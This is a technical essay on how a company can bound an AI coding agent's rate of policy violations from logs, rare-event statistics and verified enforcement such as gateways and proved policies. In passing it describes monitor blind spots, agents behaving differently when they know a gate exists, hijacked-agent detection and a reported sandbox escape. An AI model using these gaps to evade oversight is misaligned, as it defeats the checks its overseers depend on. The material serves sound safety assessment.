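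Even a 15% flag rate makes small drifts hard to detect. If 1 in 1,000 episodes starts heading toward a violation, the flag rate rises from 15% to about 15.1%, and a CUSUM would need about seven million episodes to detect that rise. Near misses can help detect a change that affects many episodes, or prompt someone to stop a particular run, but they don't reveal a rare new failure.

The company can also watch which tools the agent calls and how often. A new pattern may show that the agent has found a new way of working, or that an attacker has taken control of it. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a flaw in the simplest version, which counts calls to each tool that appeared in the training data. If a hijacked agent uses only new tools, every count is zero, no matter how many calls it makes. The company should count calls to unknown tools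 as a separate category and investigate any that occur.

Changes in users' requests appear even earlier, before the agent acts. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a system that detects them for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The system compares structured descriptions of requests, so nobody has to read the requests. These descriptions carried some information about user satisfaction, but that doesn't show they can predict violations. A new customer in another industry would change the mix of requests and might be safe. An attacker could also hide an instruction in one ordinary bug report without noticeably changing the mix.

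*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points to methods that test specifically for harmful shifts, so benign ones do not trigger costly interventions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds tool errors, human overrides and unusual sequences of calls to the list of signals. It suggests calibrating a score on past data, then applying a sequential test to that score.

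An alarm from any of these signals is a reason to review recent exposed actions, test the agent, or pause it. The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence. It does not justify applying an old upper bound to a new configuration, because the violation rate can rise without changing any of the signals.

### Replay an old log under a new rule

Before making a change, the company can estimate how much of the old log will still apply. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this by replaying logged episodes. In the paper, an agent proposes tool calls, a monitor gives each call a risk score, and a gate decides what happens to the call. The log comes from a gate that let every call run, and the company wants to know what would have happened with a stricter one.

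Replay means applying the new gate to the recorded calls and scores, one by one, until its decision first differs from what happened in the log. There are three possible outcomes:

- The gate would have allowed every call. The logged result stands.
- The gate would have stopped the episode. Any harm before the stop still counts, and the company declares how to treat the rest, for example as a failed task with no further harm.
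- The gate would have refused a call and let the agent try again. The log can't show what the agent would have done next, because it never received a refusal.

In one of the paper's examples, an episode's four calls have risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. The new gate stops an episode at any score above 0.94, so it would have stopped this one at the third call. That would have prevented harm from the fourth call but not from the second. A log that records only whether the episode caused harm therefore doesn't show whether the gate would have prevented it.

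Replay depends on two assumptions that you can't confirm from the log alone. Invariance means that, apart from the new gate, the model, tools, users and serving software all behave as they did when the log was made. No anticipation means that the agent doesn't act differently because it knows about the gate. When Zhao and colleagues used the prompt to tell the agent about a stopping gate, the gate stopped 181 of 400 episodes, compared with 153 when they didn't mention it. Ten episodes were harmful in each case, but a replay of the old log would have predicted too few stops.

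For a stopping gate, the log needs four things:

- each call's risk score, unless the company can recompute it exactly
- whether each step caused harm, or enough detail for a fixed checker to work it out
- the cost of each step, if cost is part of the decision
- the model's inputs, random seeds and serving mode, if the change requires rerunning the agent

It does not need the old gate's decisions. The timing of harm mattered most in the tests. With 300 episodes, the log supported an upper bound of 6.4% on the share of harmful episodes under a stopping gate, compared with 15.9% without the timing.

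### The log that decided neither gate

In the largest experiment, Zhao and colleagues had an open-weight model work on tasks in a sandbox and counted any executed violation of the sandbox's policy as harm. They logged 7,200 episodes in which every call ran, then considered two gates that refuse a risky call and allow two retries. They declared in advance that they would approve a gate if the 95% upper bound on harm was at most 25% of episodes and the 95% lower bound on task success was at least 37%.

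The log alone was not enough to decide on either gate. For gate 1, which would have blocked something in 14% of episodes, harm could have been anywhere from 24.4% to 34.5%. For gate 2, which would have blocked something in 41%, the range was 10.0% to 45.1%. Harm would be at the low end if the agent gave up after a refusal, and at the high end if it broke the policy whenever it had a step left. More episodes of the same kind would not have narrowed these ranges, because none would have contained a refusal.

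The researchers had saved the state of the sandbox before each high-scoring call. They restored it at the first call that each gate would have blocked, refused that call and let the agent continue. This took 3,961 reruns, 1,032 for gate 1 and 2,929 for gate 2. The calculation for gate 2 shows how the parts fit together:

| Episodes under gate 2 | Number | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| No call blocked, result taken from the log | 4,271 | 387 |
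| First block at the last step, so nothing could follow | 92 | 23 |
| First block earlier, result taken from the rerun | 2,837 | 730 |
| Total | 7,200 | 1,140 (15.8%) |

For gate 1, the same method predicted a harm rate of 27.9%. The researchers fixed both predictions before looking at live runs, where the harm rate was 28.8% for gate 1 and 16.5% for gate 2. The declared rule rejected gate 1 and approved gate 2 on both the predictions and the live runs. A cruder estimate, which treated every refusal as a stop, put gate 1's harm rate at 24.5%. Taken at face value, that figure would have led to gate 1's approval.

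Once the log existed, the reruns took 15% of the agent calls needed to test both gates live on all the tasks, and about half the calls a smaller live test would have needed to reach the same decisions reliably. These savings don't account for the work of producing the log. The agents also did not try to evade oversight, and harm was thousands of times more common than the violations in the coding agent's claims.

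When violations are rare, reruns have to match live runs very closely. Suppose the company adds a rule that would have refused an action in 50 of the coding agent's 10,000 clean episodes. Without reruns, each of the 50 might have ended in a violation, so the upper bound on the share of tasks with a violation rises from 3 to more than 50 in 10,000. If the company reruns all 50 and finds no violation, the bound returns to about 3 in 10,000, provided that the restored runs behave like live ones. But if the restored state could change the outcome in up to 10% of reruns, that alone adds 5 in 10,000 to the bound. Zhao and colleagues checked only that the restored files matched, which would not reveal a difference in a remote database or an expired credential.

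Much less of the old evidence carries over to a new model. When the researchers reran 99 episodes with the logged inputs and seeds, the old model reproduced all of them and the new model reproduced none. Even the old model reproduced only two when run with different low-level serving software. The new model might still have a similar violation rate, but the old log could not show this.

### Which records carry over

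An old episode still counts if everything the agent read, and everything that happened in response to its actions, would have been the same under the new configuration. The company has to apply this test the same way to clean episodes and those with violations.

| Change | Old episodes that still count |
|---|---|
| Stricter code rule that the agent is not told about | Those in which it would have blocked nothing, and those it would have ended, with any earlier violation |
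| Broader permission that the agent is not told about | Those in which the old limit blocked nothing |
| Different mix of tasks or users | All, reweighted by kind of task, but none for a new kind |
| Tool that works differently but has the same description | Those that did not use the tool |
| New tool in the list that the model reads | None |
| New model version, prompt or reasoning setting | None |
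| New kind of attack | None, as evidence about that attack |

The count must restart whenever the last column is "None". It must also restart after a drift alarm whose cause nobody can find, because something has changed and the company can't tell which episodes it affected. The new count should start when the company has fixed the cause or released a new configuration. It should not start at the usual CUSUM estimate of when the change began, which is the last time the score was at 0, because the agent may still be drifting. Each new count should also use a smaller error allowance than the last one did.

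Tests before a release can catch some problems early. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends grouping tests by type of risk, running each several times, comparing the results with limits fixed in advance, and recording the model and prompt versions. But a few hundred such tests cannot replace the lost log.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) presents a cautious Bayesian method for giving an old system's failure history partial credit when assessing a replacement that people believe to be better. To see the basic logic, suppose the company is 95% sure that the old agent's rate was below some bound and 90% sure, on other evidence, that the new agent's rate is no higher. It can then be at least 85% sure that the new agent's rate is below the same bound. A supplier's statement that the new model is better is not enough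 to justify the 90%.

Frequent releases may make a claim impossible to support. If the company changes the coding agent's prompt every two weeks, each configuration produces about 154,000 actions, and even a log with no violations gives an upper bound of about 19 per million. The branch claim of fewer than 10 per million takes about four weeks of logs to support, and no configuration would last that long. The company could release less often, put more of its changes into code rules that it can replay, or keep one stable configuration for the customers who rely on the claim.

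## Bound rare and severe violations

Even if drift has not made a log obsolete, it contains little evidence about the violations a company fears most. Severe violations are rare, partly because companies use their strongest safeguards against them and partly because they usually require several failures at once. People also choose which logs to cite, and a company whose agent had just leaked the customer database would not cite that agent's record.

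### A few violations can cause most of the harm

To find the expected cost of an agent's violations, the company multiplies the rate of each kind by its cost and adds up the results. This table uses invented rates and costs for the coding agent:

| Violation | True rate per million actions | Cost of each | Expected cost per million actions | Chance that a million actions include one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
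| Push to the wrong branch | 0.5 | $500 | $250 | 39% |
| Use of another task's credential | 0.1 | $50,000 | $5,000 | 10% |
| Leak of company data | 0.01 | $10 million | $100,000 | 1% |

Leaks make up 1 in 61 violations but 95% of the expected cost. An agent with these rates has a 54% chance of logging no violations in a million independent actions, and the resulting upper bound of 3 violations per million would be correct. But three violations would cost $1,500 if they were all pushes to the wrong branch and $30 million if they were all leaks. The bound therefore limits the expected cost to at most $30 million per million actions, which is about 285 times the true figure. If nobody can say what the worst leak would cost, the bound on violations doesn't limit the expected cost.

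Costs also vary within one kind of violation. A leak might expose a single harmless log file or every customer's records. A distribution is heavy-tailed when extreme values are much more common than a bell curve would predict, and in the heaviest-tailed cases a few extreme values dominate the total. One standard model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a violation costs more than x dollars might be (500/x)^1.1 for x above 500. The average cost would then be $5,500. The worst 1% of violations, which cost more than about $33,000, would account for 66% of the expected cost, and the worst 0.1% for 53%.

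If a log contained 20 such violations, there would be an 82% chance that none of them belonged to the worst 1%. In logs with none of these worst violations, the average cost is about $1,900, roughly a third of the true average. With an exponent of 1 or less instead of 1.1, the distribution has no finite average, and the observed average tends to keep rising as violations accumulate. A few violations are not enough to tell whether the exponent is above 1.

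The company should therefore make separate claims for each level of severity, as well as for each rule. A customer who wants to know about the loss of a whole database learns little from a single bound on all leaks.

### How far observation alone can go

By the rule of three, showing that an agent commits fewer than 1 violation in a billion actions takes about 3 billion actions without a violation. The coding agent would need 750 years. Running more agents shortens the test but also gives rare violations more chances to occur. A thousand such agents in the same configuration could finish in nine months, but they would take another 3 billion actions in the next nine months. If their violation rate were 1 in a billion, they would commit three violations on average in that time.

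Aviation engineers ran into this limit decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight system allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. One copy would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and budgets rarely allowed more than ten.

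The two NASA researchers then examined two ways to shorten the test. One, a reliability growth model, predicts future failure rates from how fast the rate falls as programmers fix bugs. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to appear.

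The other shortcut is to have three teams write the same program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, its chance of failing in a given hour could be from zero to about 1%. Joint failures are the only evidence of whether the versions are independent, and in a good system they are too rare to observe. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict.

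The company would make the same mistake if it multiplied the chance that its agent attempts a leak by a classifier's average miss rate. The situations that confuse the agent may confuse the classifier too, so the company has to measure the miss rate on attempts like this agent's.

Systems that receive few inputs are faster to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with one input a day needs 1.3 years of testing, compared with 1.14 million years for a system with ten inputs a second. Some of an agent's rules similarly apply to few tasks. If the coding agent has a reason to borrow a credential in only 50 tasks per quarter, observing 3,000 such tasks takes 15 years, but the company could simulate that many much faster.

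Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same limit with a Bayesian argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. As with clean actions, an observer who starts with no knowledge of a system and sees it run without failure can give only even odds that it will run as long again without failing. Even odds of a billion more failure-free hours therefore require a billion failure-free hours first. Prior knowledge can make up for a shorter run only if it is already about as strong as the conclusion. After a 1,000-hour test, an assessor who claims a median time to failure of a million hours must have believed something close to that before the test began.

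A good track record adds only limited confidence in a new configuration. Even if the coding agent's first 14 configurations had all met a strict requirement, an assessor who started with no opinion of the development method should give the 15th only a 94% chance of meeting it. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining such a record with a long test gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

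The strict requirements are still reasonable. If a critical system fails catastrophically once per billion flight hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and concluded that the basic message still held. Faster computers had made long simulated tests practical, but the doubt had shifted to whether the simulator and the program that judges each result could be trusted. They also rejected the fixed numerical limits, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands, that others had attributed to them. How much anyone can show depends on the system and the available evidence.

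Because of the infeasibility argument, some engineers want to drop probabilities for design faults altogether, while others have used it to defend certifying systems without proof that they meet their numerical targets. Littlewood and Strigini reject both positions. If the evidence cannot support the requirement, they think society should either openly accept a higher risk or not deploy the system. The problem persists, and Strigini (2025) observed in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses used to claim that accidents are sufficiently improbable "are so often wrong".

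### What 271 million driverless miles can show

Driverless cars have the largest public record of this kind. In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This is the rule of three applied to miles instead of actions. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

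Ten years later, Waymo's taxis have driven almost that far in American cities without a human driver, reaching 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. According to Waymo's analysis, its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%. These figures imply about 1,025 injury crashes for human drivers and about 185 for Waymo. Chance could plausibly shift a count of 185 by about 15% in either direction, which is far too little to explain an 82% reduction.

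The remaining doubts about injury crashes concern the comparison, such as whether the human figures come from similar roads and whether Waymo and human drivers report crashes equally often. An independent study helps address these doubts. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

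The same mileage is much weaker evidence about deaths. At RAND's rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, that mileage would fall just short of the 275 million miles required, and one death would raise the requirement to 435 million. Waymo (2026) counts serious and fatal injuries together, which provides enough crashes for a comparison but leaves the death rate uncertain. RAND's figure is also a national average, so it would be only a rough standard for city taxis.

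A good average can also hide a problem in one situation. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026, Fortune) reports that Waymo, despite a low crash rate over all miles, paused driverless freeway rides nationwide after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to intervene.

The coding agent pushes to the wrong branch often enough for the company to measure the rate, as with injury crashes, but leaks, like deaths, are too rare. The company can learn more about leaks without waiting for them to happen, but each of the following methods uses an assumption in place of some of the missing data.

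### Importance sampling

Importance sampling means testing dangerous situations more often than they occur, then correcting the result for the oversampling. Suppose that in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, the coding agent's own credential fails while someone else's is readable. A random sample of 10,000 tasks would include about one of these. The company instead tests 5,000 of these risky tasks and 5,000 ordinary ones, and the agent misuses a credential in 25 of the risky tasks and none of the ordinary ones.

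Each result gets a weight, which is the situation's share of real use divided by its share of the test. For the risky tasks, the weight is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated rate of misuse is therefore 25 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or 1 in 2 million tasks. In ordinary use, the company would have to watch about 50 million tasks to see 25 violations.

The upper bound improves much less than the estimate. Finding no violations in 5,000 ordinary tasks is still consistent with a rate of up to 6 in 10,000 among such tasks, 1,200 times the estimate. To claim anything close to 1 in 2 million, the company has to assume that misuse hardly ever happens outside the situations it identified as risky.

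DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a more automated version for robots and vehicles. A statistical model estimates the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions and selects the next tests near it. The testers then sample heavily from the region where failures seem likely, but still draw some tests from normal operation in case the model is wrong. In trials on a car's cruise control and a drone, this produced tighter bounds than ordinary random testing.

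The correction also depends on knowing how often each situation occurs in real use. If risky tasks make up 1 in 1,000 of a customer's tasks instead of the assumed 1 in 10,000, the true rate of misuse is about ten times the estimate. DNV adds that the simulator must resemble the real system closely enough.

### Multilevel splitting and milestone tests

Multilevel splitting divides a rare event into steps that are each fairly common. A leak by the coding agent might take four steps: its credential fails, it finds another one, it uses that credential to read restricted data, and it sends the data out. Suppose the first step has a 1 in 100 chance of happening, and the later steps have chances of 1 in 50, 1 in 100 and 1 in 20 once the agent has completed the step before. The product is 1 leak in 10 million tasks.

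The company runs 1,000 tasks and saves the state of the ten or so in which the credential fails. It starts 1,000 new runs from copies of those states, saves the state of each run in which the agent finds another credential, and repeats the process. After 4,000 runs, it has an estimate of the leak rate. If the runs are independent, the standard error is about half the estimate. In 4,000 ordinary runs, the company would almost certainly have seen no leak.

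Runs that start from the same saved state are not fully independent, so the real error is larger. The method also assumes that every leak passes through the chosen stages. If the agent can read company data with its own credential and paste it into a web request, it can skip the first three stages, and the estimate leaves that route out.

Tests of dangerous capabilities often use a simpler version, in which testers set up the start of each stage, or milestone, by hand. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* works out what such tests can certify when the agent never succeeds. Its example is a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, in which two Gemini models failed all ten unguided runs at each of a task's four milestones. The goal is to show with 97.5% confidence that an agent has at most a 1% chance of completing all four milestones. An attempt is one try at one milestone.

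The record is enough to certify up to 169 attempts if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if the agent keeps every milestone it has passed.

The calculation starts with the highest success rates that could plausibly have produced 40 failures in 40 tests. In the worst case, the agent has an 8.8% chance of passing each milestone and would fail all 40 tests 2.5% of the time. Its chance of passing four milestones in a row is then 0.088^4, or about 6 in 100,000.

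When a failure erases all progress, the agent needs four consecutive successes. In 169 attempts, such a streak can start at any of the first 166, so the chance of completing the task is at most 166 × 0.00006, or just under 1%. A more exact calculation that accounts for attempts wasted in failed streaks raises the limit to 185 attempts.

When the agent keeps its progress, the four successes can have any number of failures between them. In ten attempts, there are 210 ways to choose which four succeed, and the chance of at least four successes is about 0.8%. In 11 attempts, there are 330 ways, and the chance rises to 1.2%, which is already too high. In 20 attempts, the chance is about 9%.

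The difference grows with the number of attempts. While success remains rare, doubling the attempts roughly doubles the risk if failures erase progress, but multiplies it by up to about 16 if the agent keeps its progress and has already made many attempts. To certify a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, the method in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* requires about 1,200 failed tests if failures erase progress and 16 million if the agent keeps it.

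Giving the coding agent a fresh workspace for each task erases its progress only if nothing useful remains elsewhere. If the agent found a credential and saved it in its notes or a shared repository, later tasks start one milestone further on. The company should assume that progress carries over unless it has checked every place where information could persist.

Both limits assume that the agent is at least as likely to succeed from the testers' prepared states as from any state it reaches in real use. The tests can't confirm this. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* cites earlier research in which milestone estimates could be lower than the agent's actual success rate. The limits also fail if the agent can skip a milestone or reach the goal by another route.

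### Extreme-value extrapolation

A prompt that produced a safe answer once may produce a harmful one on the thousandth try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict failures that have not yet occurred by measuring, for each test prompt, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then use the ten highest probabilities to forecast the highest probability among many more prompts.

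The forecast relies on a regularity in the extremes of many distributions. Let Q be the probability that only 1 in n prompts exceeds. As n grows, −ln Q tends to fall by the same factor each time n increases tenfold. For example, suppose the company measures this probability for 1,000 of the coding agent's tasks. The agent breaks a rule with probability at least 0.01% in the top 1% of tasks and at least 0.1% in the top 0.1%. Between these two points, −ln Q falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Continuing the trend gives:

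| Number of tasks | −ln Q | Forecast probability of a violation on the worst task |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 | 5% |

Jones and colleagues fit a line to ten points instead of two. They tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fit a bell curve to all the scores.

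A company can use forecasts this accurate as a warning that a failure is likely, but they are too coarse to show that a rate is just below a tolerated limit. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. The forecasts also depend heavily on which prompts happened to be in the small test set, because they use only the ten highest values.

The method assumes that test prompts and future prompts come from the same distribution, and that the trend continues beyond the data. A new kind of customer or an attacker who adapts to the model breaks the first assumption. A failure that needs a condition absent from all 1,000 tasks breaks the second, because the measured probabilities don't reflect it.

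The amount of computing required is another obstacle for agents. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues could read a probability directly from the model's calculations. But an agent's violation may take many steps, so the company would have to estimate its probability by repeating whole episodes. Measuring a probability of 0.01% that way takes tens of thousands of runs of a single task.

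### Near misses

Near misses, which here include attempts that a safeguard blocked, can help detect drift and estimate a violation rate. If the company knows how often they occur and what share become violations, it can multiply the two to estimate the rate.

Suppose the coding agent's log of a million actions contains 20 blocked attempts to send company data out. To estimate the safeguard's miss rate, the company stages 3,000 similar attempts, and the safeguard blocks them all. Allowing a 2.5% chance of error for each bound, the upper bounds are 31 attempts per million actions and 1.23 misses per 1,000 attempts. Multiplying them gives an upper bound of 3.8 leaks per 100 million actions, below the 5 allowed under the data rule. To show that the leak rate is within that limit from clean actions alone, the company would have needed 60 million.

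This works only if the attempts are independent, the staged attempts are as hard to stop as real ones, and every leak has to get past this safeguard. A leak through a channel that the safeguard doesn't examine produces no near miss. The agent's persistence matters too. OpenAI's earlier models gave up when they hit the sandbox that a later model escaped, so their blocked attempts gave no warning.

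Borrowing the ratio of near misses to severe events from another system is riskier still. By Waymo's own figures, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer serious ones. Anyone who assumed the human ratio of serious to minor crashes would have predicted only an 82% reduction in serious crashes, or 3.6 times as many as occurred. That prediction would have overestimated the risk, but an agent could also make fewer small mistakes than its predecessor while a larger share of its mistakes are disastrous.

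### Estimate how much the log has not yet covered

All four methods require someone to have thought of the dangerous situation, or at least to have included something like it in a test. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, instead addresses how often the agent will do something of a kind that the log doesn't contain.

The company sorts the logged actions into kinds, for example by tool, command and type of target. It then divides the number of kinds that occur exactly once by the total number of actions to estimate the share of future actions that will be of a new kind. If 120 kinds occur exactly once among 50,000 actions, the estimate is 120/50,000, or 0.24%, which is about 1 in 417 actions.

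This is because 120 of the 50,000 logged actions are each the only one of their kind in the log. Each would have been new to someone who had seen the rest of the log, so their share is a good estimate of the chance that the next action will be of a new kind. The company should therefore expect about 120 of the next 50,000 actions to be of kinds that its log does not contain.

The 120 logged actions that occurred only once were of rare kinds, as the unseen actions would be, and none was a violation. By the rule of three, at most about 3 in 120 such actions are violations. Multiplying 3/120 by their share of the log, 120/50,000, gives 3/50,000, the same bound that the whole log gives. The Good–Turing estimate of 0.24% therefore does not improve the bound on the violation rate, and it should not be quoted as that bound. It measures how much of the agent's future work will be of kinds that nobody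 has examined, which matters when a single new kind of action could do great damage.

The result depends on how finely the company divides actions into kinds. The share of actions that count as new can range from almost none, if the company groups them only by tool name, to nearly all, if it treats every file name as a separate kind. Before counting, the company should settle on categories that distinguish actions by the harm they could do.

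Clustering makes the estimate too low. An agent that discovers a new command often uses it several times in the same episode, so the command counts as familiar even though it appeared in only one episode out of hundreds. Counting episodes instead of actions avoids this. If the 50,000 actions come from 500 episodes and 90 kinds appear in only one episode each, the next episode will contain 0.18 new kinds on average (90/500). Nearly one episode in five could then include something new, although the estimate per action was only 0.24%.

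Good–Turing also assumes that future actions come from the same source as the logged ones. A new model or tool can introduce many new kinds of action at once, and an attacker will deliberately look for them. The estimate doesn't distinguish a harmless new command from a disastrous one, so the company still has to find out what each new kind of action can do.

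## Combine the log with evidence about the enforcement mechanism

The company can't wait for the 60 million clean actions needed to support its data claim, but it can examine what would stop a leak. If all outgoing traffic passes through one gateway, and the gateway blocks everything the policy forbids, the agent cannot leak data by that route however often it tries. This is an architecture claim, and it depends on assumptions that a log can't prove. However, the log can show that an assumption is false, often through events much more common than leaks.

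| Evidence | Assumption that remains | How a log can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete mediation: every action passes through a check | No route avoids the check | Search outside records for effects without a matching check |
| Least privilege: the agent has only the permissions it needs | No stronger credential is within its reach | Search the credential service's log for uses of other credentials |
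| Proof or exhaustive check of the policy | The policy expresses what the company intended, and the software follows it | Run logged actions through the policy and review unexpected decisions |
| Configuration check | The checked settings are in force in every episode | Attempt a harmless forbidden action in each episode and confirm that the log shows a block |
| Attack tests | The tests resemble what the agent and real attackers do | Compare the blocked attempts in the log with the attacks tested |

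### Check every action and grant few permissions

Saltzer and Schroeder set out complete mediation and least privilege as principles of computer security in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written company policies into checks on an agent's tool calls, also relies on a third principle, that the protection mechanism should be small and simple enough to verify. Some other systems for agents depart from this principle by using a language model during enforcement. One of them, VeriGuard, verifies its policy code in advance, but a model translates the agent's data into the form the code expects, and a proof about the code doesn't cover that translation.

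To test whether all connections go through the gateway, the company compares the gateway's decisions with an independent record of what left the network, just as it checks the agent's log for missing entries. A single connection without a matching decision shows that traffic can bypass the gateway.

A log can also show which permissions to withdraw. Suppose the coding agent is allowed to read the customer database but did so in none of its 10,000 episodes. By the rule of three, at most about 3 in 10,000 similar tasks need this permission, so withdrawing it would rarely interfere with the agent's work. It would also prevent the agent from reading the database and leaking its contents.

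### What a proof covers

A proof can cover all possible sequences of actions, not just those in the log. *Tether* (2026) describes a policy engine whose users can prove, for example, that secret data never reaches the agent's context. The proof shows by induction that the state stays safe after any number of actions, because it starts safe and every permitted action keeps it safe. A language model writes the proof, and Lean, a proof checker, verifies it. If the model finds no proof, it can look for a sequence of actions that breaks the rule.

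Such checks find mistakes that are easy to overlook. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes an agent that may delete two files, A and B, once each. The software tries permissions in order, starting with the one for B. Someone then widens that permission to cover either file. When the agent deletes A, it now uses up the widened permission, so it can no longer delete B, which should be allowed, but can delete A a second time, which should be forbidden.

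Their own system has a core proved in Lean, and they list what users must still trust. The list includes the Python code around the core, the descriptions of what each tool does, and the assumption that every relevant effect passes through a point the policy covers. The proofs also assume that the agent makes one call at a time.

The policy itself can be incomplete. In another of their examples, an agent should remove the private fields from a report and send the result to Alice. An early version of the policy checked that the text was public and that the recipient was Alice, but not that the text came from the report. The software would have enforced this policy perfectly even if the agent had sent Alice some other public text.

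### Compare the proved policy with real traffic

Production software can differ from the model that engineers proved correct. Amazon Web Services built Cedar, a language for access policies, by proving properties of a simple model in Lean and writing the production code separately in Rust. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) reports that work on the proofs uncovered four bugs and that tests on millions of random inputs uncovered 21 more. Ten of the 21 came from tests that compared the production code with the model. Another eight came from tests of parsing and formatting, and the parser had no model.

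Real traffic can test whether the specification is right. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues describe in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* how Amazon replaced the engine that decides who may access its cloud services. They proved that the new code met a specification of the old engine's behaviour, then ran both engines on production requests. The comparison revealed unusual cases that the specification had missed. The eighth version agreed with the old engine on 10^15 requests, and Amazon put it into service in 2024.

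Even this record can't rule out rare errors. If the requests were independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 disagreements in 10^15 requests. The engine handles over a billion requests per second, so at that bound the two versions would disagree about once every four days. Agreement also shows only that the new engine behaves like the old one, and the old one might be wrong.

The software company can do the same on a smaller scale by running its million logged actions through a new policy without enforcing it. Engineers review every action the policy would have blocked and a sample of those it would have allowed. A mistake in the policy might affect hundreds of ordinary actions, so engineers could find it in the log long before a leak exposed it.

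### Configuration checks and attack tests

A misconfiguration like the one in Anthropic's test environments can leave open a connection that a filter should block. To check for this, the company can run a small program in the agent's sandbox that attempts a harmless forbidden connection at the start of each episode. If the filter blocks all 10,000 attempts, the upper bound on the share of episodes that start without a working filter is 3 in 10,000. The filter could still fail later in an episode.

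After some policy changes, the old evidence about the policy still applies. Cedar's tools can search for a request that one set of policies allows and another does not, and prove that none exists. If the old and new policies allow exactly the same requests, the old evidence remains valid. Nothing comparable exists for a new language model. In a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Chambers (2025) argues that changing one line of code or one parameter of a neural network invalidates every claim based on safe operating hours, which is too strict for policy changes like these. Chambers cites the Cloudflare outage of July 2019, when a single faulty firewall rule took down a large part of the internet.

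Attack tests cover situations that ordinary use rarely produces, but only those that the testers thought of. Comparing the tests with the log can reveal some of what they missed. Suppose the log contains 20 blocked attempts to send data out, and five used a route that the testers never tried. The tests then missed a quarter of the attempts the agent made even without an attacker. This check is only partial, because a determined attacker could still find a new route if the testers had tried every route in the log.

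### Conservative Bayesian inference

Before it reads the log, a company that has examined its safeguards has some reason to expect few violations. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, which nobody can fully justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief, such as "we are 90% confident that the rate is below this target". The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the least favourable answer.

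Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to driverless cars:

1. The developer aims for cars that are 100 times safer than human drivers, or 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles. Before road testing, the assessor is 90% confident that the cars meet this target.
2. The claim to support is weaker, namely that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, with at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The assessor wants 95% confidence in it.
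3. The worst prior for a record without deaths puts the whole 90% exactly at the target, because safer cars would be more likely to produce such a record. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate. Cars there fail the claim, but are more likely than any worse cars to get through the test without a death.
4. Bayes' rule updates these two probabilities as the miles accumulate.

After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

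0.9e^(−εn) / (0.9e^(−εn) + 0.1e^(−pn))

where ε is the target rate and p is the human rate. After 69 million miles, cars at the target rate would have had no deaths 99% of the time, and cars at the human rate 47% of the time. Multiplying by the prior probabilities gives 0.893 and 0.047, and the first number is 95% of the total. The assessor therefore needs 69 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million in the RAND calculation.

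The method cannot support a claim that the rate is below the target, however long the test. The assessor has given no reason to think that the rate is lower, so the worst prior puts it at the target.

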